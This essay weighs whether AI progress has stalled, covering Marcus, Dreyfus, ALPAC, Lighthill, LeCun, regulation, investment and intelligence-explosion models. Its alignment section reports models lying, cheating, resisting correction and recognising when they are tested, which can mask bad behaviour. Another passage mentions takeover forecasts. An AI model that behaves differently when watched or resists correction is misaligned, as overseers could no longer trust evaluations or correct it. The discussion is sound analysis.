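Marcus's essay called for hybrids of deep learning with symbol manipulation, by which he meant storing information in symbols and applying general operations to them, as algebra does. The rule *x* = *y* + 2 works for every *y*, including numbers nobody has tried. He thought a neural network, by contrast, handles cases well only if they resemble its training examples. He also pointed to a 2021 competition to play the dungeon game NetHack, in which a program built on symbol manipulation beat the best deep learning entry by three to one.

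In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus compared language models to fast, reflexive thinking and classical AI to deliberate reasoning. He said that combining the two would get AI part of the way. In July 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had "accidentally vindicated" such hybrids, because both could write programs and run them. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 25.4% of the questions on a very hard general exam without tools and 38.6% with them.

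Marcus deserves credit for recommending hybrids three years before those models came out, when he thought many in the field rejected symbols entirely. The software that runs a model's program manipulates symbols in exactly the sense he meant.

Pachocki has the opposite view. He writes that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. In his view, reinforcement learning, prompts and longer reasoning bring out abilities that pretraining has already created. GPT-4, for example, was the first of OpenAI's models good enough at prediction to benefit much from writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had also been giving its models open problems in mathematics for over a year, but results came in large numbers only after it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. This is some evidence for his view,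 but the new model may have differed in other ways, and Pachocki works for a company that has invested heavily in pretraining.

One way to weigh the two readings is to remove the symbolic parts and see how well a system performs without them. Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad come close to such a test. In 2024 Google DeepMind scored 28 points, a silver-medal level, using both systems that wrote proofs in Lean and a geometry program with a built-in engine for logical deduction. Stanford HAI records that a year later the company's Gemini Deep Think reached gold with 35 points, working entirely in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. The problems differ from year to year, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a system without symbolic parts did at least as well as the earlier hybrids.

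The mathematics of 2026 supports Marcus better, because hardly anyone could trust a 76,000-line proof without a program to check it. Even there, though, the neural network finds the argument and the symbolic program checks whether it holds.

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, shows what supporters had said before the additions. Sutton argued that two general methods, search and learning, keep outperforming other approaches because they can use ever more computing power, while knowledge that researchers build in by hand helps for a while and then hinders progress. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning closely fit his description of the general methods, so a reader in 2019 could have counted both as part of the approach.

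Sutton has since turned against language models, and R&D World quotes him saluting Marcus for being the first to argue that they have limits. But he did not join Marcus in supporting hybrids. He objects that language models imitate what people have written when they should learn from their own experience, so he is calling for more learning.

Chollet's account of o3 falls between these positions. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning much as a program might search through possible programs. He had long recommended combining deep learning with this kind of search. OpenAI's staff described o3 more simply, as a language model with much additional reinforcement learning.

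Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning look like extensions of the same approach. The network that learned to predict text also writes the reasoning, without handwritten rules for how to think. A tool that runs programs is a different kind of component, so systems that include one are hybrids. In most of them, though, the network determines when to call the tool and writes the program that the tool runs.

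This falls some way short of the prediction in Marcus's essay that deep learning would be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs. His claim would also be too easy to satisfy if any use of ordinary software counted as a hybrid. He notes that virtually all software manipulates symbols, and GPT-3 ran on such software too.

Marcus's claims about reliability are better supported. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 report, the best model read analog clocks in pictures correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, within a year of the gold medal in mathematics. On tests of professional work in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and law, models scored between 60% and 90%. In November 2026, thezvi still considered AI remarkably bad at writing. Brockman accepts that the models are "very jagged", superhuman at some tasks but unable to do others that anyone can do, though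 he expects their weakest abilities to keep improving. Marcus thinks the unevenness comes from the models' structure, and says he described it as early as 1998.

It is still unclear whether this weakness is fundamental. Developers have fixed many particular failures, but often after the failures became well known, so the fix may have been training on those very tasks. Models would provide better evidence by doing well on unfamiliar tasks the first time they were tested. The ARC tests can't show this because ARC Prize picks tasks that models fail, and lists of embarrassing mistakes also include only failures. Someone would have to draw a new set of tasks every year, at random from what people do at work and at home, without first checking how models perform on them.

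## What follows if progress has stalled

Even if a field has stalled on a stated measure for longer than its earlier lulls, the stall alone does not show that the field's goal is impossible, that funders should stop paying, that researchers should change their approach, or that governments can put off making rules. People have drawn all of these conclusions from stalls, but each needs at least one more premise, which they often leave out.

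### From a stall to impossibility

Dreyfus's argument of 1965 had four steps:

1. After early successes, AI stalled in all four of the areas he reviewed.
2. In each area, people avoid the difficulty through a kind of thinking that programs lack.
3. So intelligence is discontinuous. Digital computers can do some of it and can't do the rest, however good the programs get.
4. AI is already close to the boundary.

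Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activity into four areas. He expected computers to manage simple association, such as looking words up in a mechanical dictionary, and simple formal tasks, such as playing nim or reading a typed page. He expected them to handle complex formal tasks, such as chess and Go, only to a small extent. He considered the fourth area totally intractable. It included guessing riddles, translating ordinary language by understanding it in context, and recognising varied or distorted patterns.

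The missing premise in Dreyfus's argument is that no program could get the same results as people in a different way. A chess player may notice an undefended rook through a vague awareness of the whole board, but a machine can find it by checking every piece. To support the premise, Dreyfus would have needed either a proof, like the later one about perceptrons, or a record of continued failure as researchers tried very different methods on computers thousands of times more powerful, and in 1965 he had neither.

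Papert called stagnation the keystone of Dreyfus's theory, since the rest of the theory depended on the discontinuity and the discontinuity depended on the stall. This is slightly unfair, because by Papert's own count Dreyfus had two other reasons for believing in a discontinuity, neither of which depends on how fast AI was advancing: people sometimes seem to think in wholes that defy analysis, and some activities supposedly can't be put into rules at all. But these reasons don't show that the boundary is near, and for that Dreyfus did rely on the field's difficulties at the time. He told readers willing to accept empirical evidence that they had "only to look at the promises and the results".

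Later AI has refuted Dreyfus's conclusion. Digital computers now translate in context, recognise distorted patterns and beat champions at chess and Go. A language model produces its answers by performing billions of discrete, determinate operations, though Dreyfus doubted that anyone could break intelligent behaviour down into such operations even approximately.

The second step has held up better. Dreyfus quoted the engineer Claude Shannon, who suspected that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, one that would work naturally with patterns and vague similarities and whose individual components would not carry out simple, easily described functions. This describes a neural network fairly well. Dreyfus was right that the programs of his time lacked something. He was wrong to see this as a limit of digital computers, because programmers eventually supplied what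 was missing with software that runs on them.

### Two reports that cut off the money

In 1964 the American agencies that funded machine translation research asked for an independent assessment. A committee called ALPAC, led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, published it in November 1966. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

A stall justifies cutting funding only if the money would do more good elsewhere, and ALPAC gathered evidence on this point too. It found more translators than there was work for, and concluded that there was no emergency in translation. In one experiment it cited, people who read raw machine output were 21% slower and understood 29% less than when they read human translations. Correcting the output by hand saved little or no time. The committee recommended spending on basic research in computational linguistics and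 on tools to help human translators.

Funders followed ALPAC's advice on what to cut more readily than its advice on what to fund. American support for machine translation almost disappeared for over a decade. Critics complained that ALPAC had considered only the American government's needs, which were mostly for translation from Russian into English. Machine translation soon proved useful to others, who accepted rough text or worked in a very narrow subject. The US Air Force adopted a system called Systran in 1970, the European Commission bought a version in 1976, and from 1977 a Canadian program translated weather forecasts into French.

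Good machine translation of ordinary prose took about fifty years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit fifty years away is worth less than a tenth of the same benefit today, so an agency that wanted Russian papers translated had good reason to hire human translators. ALPAC's advice was defensible even though the goal turned out to be achievable.

The cuts may also have done harm that ALPAC did not account for. In 1969 Pierce published a scathing letter about research on speech recognition, and Bell Laboratories dropped the subject for some years. IBM continued, and in the late 1980s its speech researchers applied their statistical methods to translation, where they eventually displaced handwritten rules. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper about machine translation. Nobody could have foreseen either result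 in 1966. Such cases are a reason to keep a little research going in many fields, but a funder can't tell from them which stalled field to keep supporting.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who had not worked on AI, to review the field. In his 1973 report, he divided AI into automation for practical purposes, computer models of the brain, and a category between them that included robots and general problem-solving programs. He thought the first two were worth supporting for their own sake, but that work in the middle category had disappointed everyone. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the same exponential growth that limited chess programs, for the failure of methods that had worked on toy problems.

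Lighthill's conclusion depended on the premise that the general research contributed nothing to the other two kinds. He had less evidence for this than ALPAC had for its conclusions, since he relied on reading and conversations and did not compare the costs or results of competing methods. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, replied that the three categories left out what he and his colleagues studied, which was intelligence itself, apart from any application or brain. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. The historian Jon Agar later found that the council had given Lighthill some initial direction, so the report was less independent than it looked.

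British funding for AI shrank until only a few universities received it. It recovered in 1983, when the government responded to a Japanese computing programme with its own, worth about £350 million over five years.

Lighthill was right that the combinatorial explosion defeated the general methods of his day, but wrong about the category of research he wanted to cut, because today's language models are general systems that companies adapt to particular jobs. However, these models descend from neural networks, and British AI researchers were doing little work on those in 1973, so more money for the existing projects might not have produced language models any sooner.

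### Stalled, so change the approach

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, when he left to start his own company. Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that LeCun believes the way forward is a new kind of AI called a world model, trained on physical data instead of just language.

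A world model learns to predict how a scene will change, including what will happen if the system acts, so the system can plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. LeCun's version predicts an abstract description of the next moment rather than every pixel of a video, because details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree are unpredictable.

He supports the case for video with a calculation about children. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second, the child has taken in

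16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The calculation shows that video is plentiful, but not that models learn more per byte from video than from text. Successive frames are nearly identical, while text is a summary that people have already made.

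LeCun thinks language models are like Dreyfus's tree climber trying to reach the moon, however fast they improve, so his position doesn't depend on a stall. But people also cite the supposed stall of 2025 as a reason to switch to world models. This only follows if a rival approach would progress faster for the same effort. A stall in one approach isn't evidence of that, because the alternatives may be slower still.

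The evidence would be a series of results on tasks that both approaches attempt, with the effort behind each recorded. By Laudan's standard for pursuing an approach, the new one doesn't have to be ahead yet. If it scores 10 on a suitable scale and gains 15 points a year, while the established one scores 80 and gains 2, it will catch up in a little over five years if both rates hold. In June 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video and only 62 hours of robot recordings. Controlling robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories, it succeeded in about 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. This is good evidence that the approach deserves to be pursued in robotics, but a single result can't establish a rate of progress, and nobody has shown that the same system could learn to write programs or prove theorems.

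### Stalled, so rules can wait

A few days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, wrote that the "doomer" narratives had been wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved. Sacks mainly argued that no company had pulled away from the others. This is weak evidence about the pace of progress, because companies can stay level while all advancing quickly.

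Anyone who concludes from a stall that rules can wait must also assume that AI becomes seriously dangerous only when it is much more capable than it is now, and that governments will have time to act once progress resumes.

Evidence against the first premise emerged within weeks. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an attack on about thirty organisations by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude for an estimated 80% to 90% of the work and got into a few of their targets. So even if AI had stopped improving with that summer's models, it would still have been a danger to computer security. The Indian Express mentions several more hacking incidents in 2026, in which AI agents acted on their own. Gary Marcus, who agreed that language models had disappointed, had long wanted stricter rules for them, partly because they were unreliable.

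The second premise depends on how long it takes to introduce rules. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024, with most duties to follow later. Suppose a government needs four years to introduce a rule, and estimates a 15% chance that the systems it fears will arrive within four years and a 35% chance that they will arrive within seven. If it waits three years before starting, the chance that the systems arrive before the rule rises from 15% to 35%. A stall should lower both estimates, but only to the extent that it is evidence about progress in the coming years.

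Waiting to regulate has advantages too, because a rule written during a stall may not suit the technology that follows. The first draft of the EU's AI Act had no specific provisions for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them later. This risk is a better argument for requirements that don't depend on technical details, such as reporting serious incidents, than for having no rules.

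In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl published *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which disputed that progress had stalled. Since the beginning of the year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. The best score on a test of graduate-level science had risen from 75% to 85%, which cut errors by two fifths. Most of these gains had not required larger training runs. They took this as a sign that more clever techniques remained to be found and that capabilities were more likely to keep improving than to plateau.

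They were right about what happened next, but their reasoning was incomplete. One successful technique shows that researchers had not yet run out of ideas, but gives little indication of how many are left. If much of the gain came from longer reasoning, as Ord argued, companies could not repeat that part of it cheaply.

### Stalled, so investment will collapse

In an interview with The Guardian that Landymore quotes, Yoshua Bengio, another winner of the Turing Award for deep learning, saw "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning an unforeseen difficulty without a quick solution. He said this could cause a financial crash, because many of the people putting trillions of dollars into AI expect advances to continue at about the current pace. He also called a stall unlikely, but an unlikely event can be worth preparing for if it would do enough damage.

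The missing premise is that current prices make sense only if AI keeps advancing. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital accepts this, and wrote that nothing short of artificial general intelligence would justify the investments proposed for the next ten years. The technology analyst Benedict Evans disagrees. He thinks AI can change advertising, search and software without it, and he noted that the oil and gas industry spends about $600 billion a year. By the spring of 2026 that comparison was less reassuring, because Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion between them that year, according to Tom's Hardware.

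A standard formula for valuing a company shows why even a slowdown could be costly. If profits grow at a steady rate for ever, then

value = next year's profit / (required return − growth rate)

Investors who require a 10% return and expect a company's profits to grow 6% a year will pay 25 times next year's profit for it. If they come to expect 3% growth, they will pay only about 14 times. The company loses 43% of its value, although its profits are still rising and its products still work. Investors who had borrowed to buy the shares could be ruined.

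Evidence for the premise would therefore come from companies' accounts, and would need to show how much of their past spending they could recover by selling today's models at today's rate of improvement. Deals between AI companies make this harder to judge. Landymore gives the example of the chipmaker Nvidia, which pledged up to $100 billion to OpenAI, while OpenAI agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. Some of the demand for chips thus comes from money the seller provided.

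Investment can also collapse while a technology advances. Telecommunications shares crashed in 2000 after companies had laid far more cable than they could sell, but internet traffic kept growing rapidly. A fall in AI shares would therefore not prove that research has stalled. However, a crash could cause a stall if companies could no longer afford the growth in computing power that much of their progress depends on.

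### A stall in alignment research

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on the problem for years and then concluded that the field was progressing too slowly. In January 2024 it announced that it would put its main effort into persuading governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, made the case to the public in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

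1. AI companies are on course to build systems far more capable than people.
2. Nobody knows how to give such a system the goals its makers want, because developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece.
3. Alignment research will not solve the problem in time.
4. A system with the wrong goals and that much ability would probably kill everyone.
5. So governments should stop companies from building it.

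The third step compares the speed of alignment research with the speed of AI progress. Alignment research could be advancing steadily and still be too slow, or it could have stalled without causing any danger if AI had stalled too. This is the only argument in this section that needs rapid progress in one field and slow progress in another, so someone who thinks AI has stalled can't consistently use it to call for an urgent halt.

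Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, published a detailed list of disagreements with Yudkowsky in 2022. He accepted that people might have to get alignment right at the first critical attempt, but he expected them to learn a lot before then from trial and error with weaker systems. The dispute over whether the field has stalled is largely about whether results from weaker systems carry over to more capable ones. A researcher who thinks they do will count many experiments as progress, while Yudkowsky can reply that those experiments don't bring the field closer to its goal.

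Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that alignment was unsolved but looked increasingly solvable. Researchers can measure how often models lie, cheat or resist correction, but these measurements have an unusual weakness because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model remarked that it was being tested in more than a tenth of its conversations with an automated auditor. A falling rate of bad behaviour could therefore mean that models are better aligned or that they recognise tests more often. To show that alignment is keeping up, researchers would need methods that find hidden goals planted in models by other researchers, and that keep finding them as models get stronger.

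The last step also depends on whether governments could enforce a halt and would use the time well. If companies in one country stopped and those in another did not, the halt might only change who builds the system.

Christiano has since come to support a pause, but for a different reason. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he said in November 2026 that AI was on course for very rapid progress, with a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. Someone can accept this argument without believing that alignment research has stalled, as long as they believe that AI is about to move much faster than alignment research can.

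### From rapid progress to an intelligence explosion

Unlike the arguments about stagnation, Christiano's forecast and others like it start from rapid progress and conclude that it will feed on itself. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that such self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

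Good's argument omits the premise that improvements don't get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Tom Cunningham and his colleagues turn this into a testable condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask what would happen if a company stopped adding staff and computing power and relied only on its own past improvements. Let *E* be the percentage by which the output of new improvements rises when the efficiency of the company's methods rises by 1%. It has two parts:

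*E* = effect of old ideas on finding new ones + (effect of better methods on AI's abilities × effect of those abilities on research)

The first part covers how discoveries ordinarily make later ones easier or harder. The second is the feedback loop through AI. Progress accelerates by itself if *E* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. With *E* at 0.5, for example, doubling the efficiency of the methods raises the output of new improvements by only 41%, so the growth rate falls by 29%. With *E* at 1.2, the same doubling multiplies output by 2.3, and the growth rate rises by 15%.

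Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9%, based on what companies have reported about their engineers. A ten-point gain would then raise productivity about 2.4-fold, short of the roughly fourfold rise required. They describe this as a rough calculation and say that the productivity gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

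In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) is more sceptical. He thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% imply that less than twice as strong would be enough. He refers to the same model, so the difference presumably comes from the data. According to the summary of his case in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, OpenAI's figures show AI automating only short pieces of research, and each further gain takes exponentially more money and computing power.

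In September, Naam also wrote that there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of this acceleration, in which case Anthropic's pace would have risen by a little under a fifth without AI's help. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

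The finding contradicts Naam's statement about acceleration, but it doesn't establish an explosion, because Cunningham's condition concerns a company whose other inputs stay fixed, and Anthropic's were growing. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before. But *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports the objection that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on computing that is growing even faster than its models' abilities. Both could be true if the extra money went into experiments and running AI researchers, since METR was describing only training.

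METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but according to Infobae, it changed its mind several times about the possible obstacles and has little confidence in the conclusion. Readers can't check the conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of that evidence was open to several plausible interpretations.

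Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but they illustrate how a bottleneck works. Suppose AI makes part of the research 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The company as a whole then moves twice as fast if AI handles about 55% of the work:

1 / (0.45 + 0.55 / 12) ≈ 2

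If AI did its share of the work instantly, the company would still move only 2.2 times as fast as without AI, because the other 45% would take as long as before. Doubling the company's speed again would require AI to take over more of the work. To judge whether an explosion is coming, we therefore need to know which parts AI can't yet do and how quickly that share is shrinking.

Some kinds of work may stay hard for AI for a long time. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that AI can make its own training data in mathematics and programming, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Work that nobody can check automatically still needs data from people or the real world. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, is more optimistic about the speed of progress. He says AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went within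 a few years from failing to add four-digit numbers to solving a famous open problem. The comparison is imperfect because checking a proof is easy, while testing a new training method can require an expensive experiment.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration need not become a literal explosion, in which abilities head for infinity by a fixed date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such an explosion requires the generation time, the time needed to go once round the loop, to approach zero rapidly. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the one before. If the generations take 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. If each takes 12 months divided by its generation number (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), progress is still faster than exponential, but abilities don't reach infinity by any date. Ten generations take about three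 years and a hundred take just over five. If training and testing a model always takes at least three months, growth settles into a doubling every three months.

A doubling every three months would still be far faster than AI has progressed so far, and governments would struggle to respond. A company can also lose control of its systems without an intelligence explosion, so the case for close supervision doesn't depend on one. *Iron Makes Iron* defends using AI to improve AI as a long-standing practice, but opposes letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight.

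Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Before its planned share offering, the company told investors that it might imminently meet this threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has also passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. People can judge whether such a threshold has been met without settling whether an explosion will follow.

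### How forecasters have done

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested predictions of how fast AI would progress. In 2022 it asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, to predict results on three benchmarks and when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given an 8.6% chance of this happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Averaged over the medal and the three benchmarks, the experts had given a 25% chance of results as good as those achieved, and the superforecasters about 10%.

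Four questions are too few to show how biased the forecasters were, especially since the same technical advances improved several of the results. But in 2026 the institute judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, that year's panel put its arrival at 2050 and the superforecasters put it at 2047. The definition required a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

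Correcting these dates by moving them earlier assumes that people who underestimate benchmark scores also underestimate how soon AI will be able to do whole jobs, and the evidence on this is mixed. Naam's data from OpenAI and Google put AI well behind *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, while thezvi thinks that METR's finding puts it several months ahead. Both may be right because they concern different measures, the length of the tasks that AI can finish and the speed at which a company improves its models.

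The forecasters of 2022 also predicted the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and expected more progress than occurred, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.
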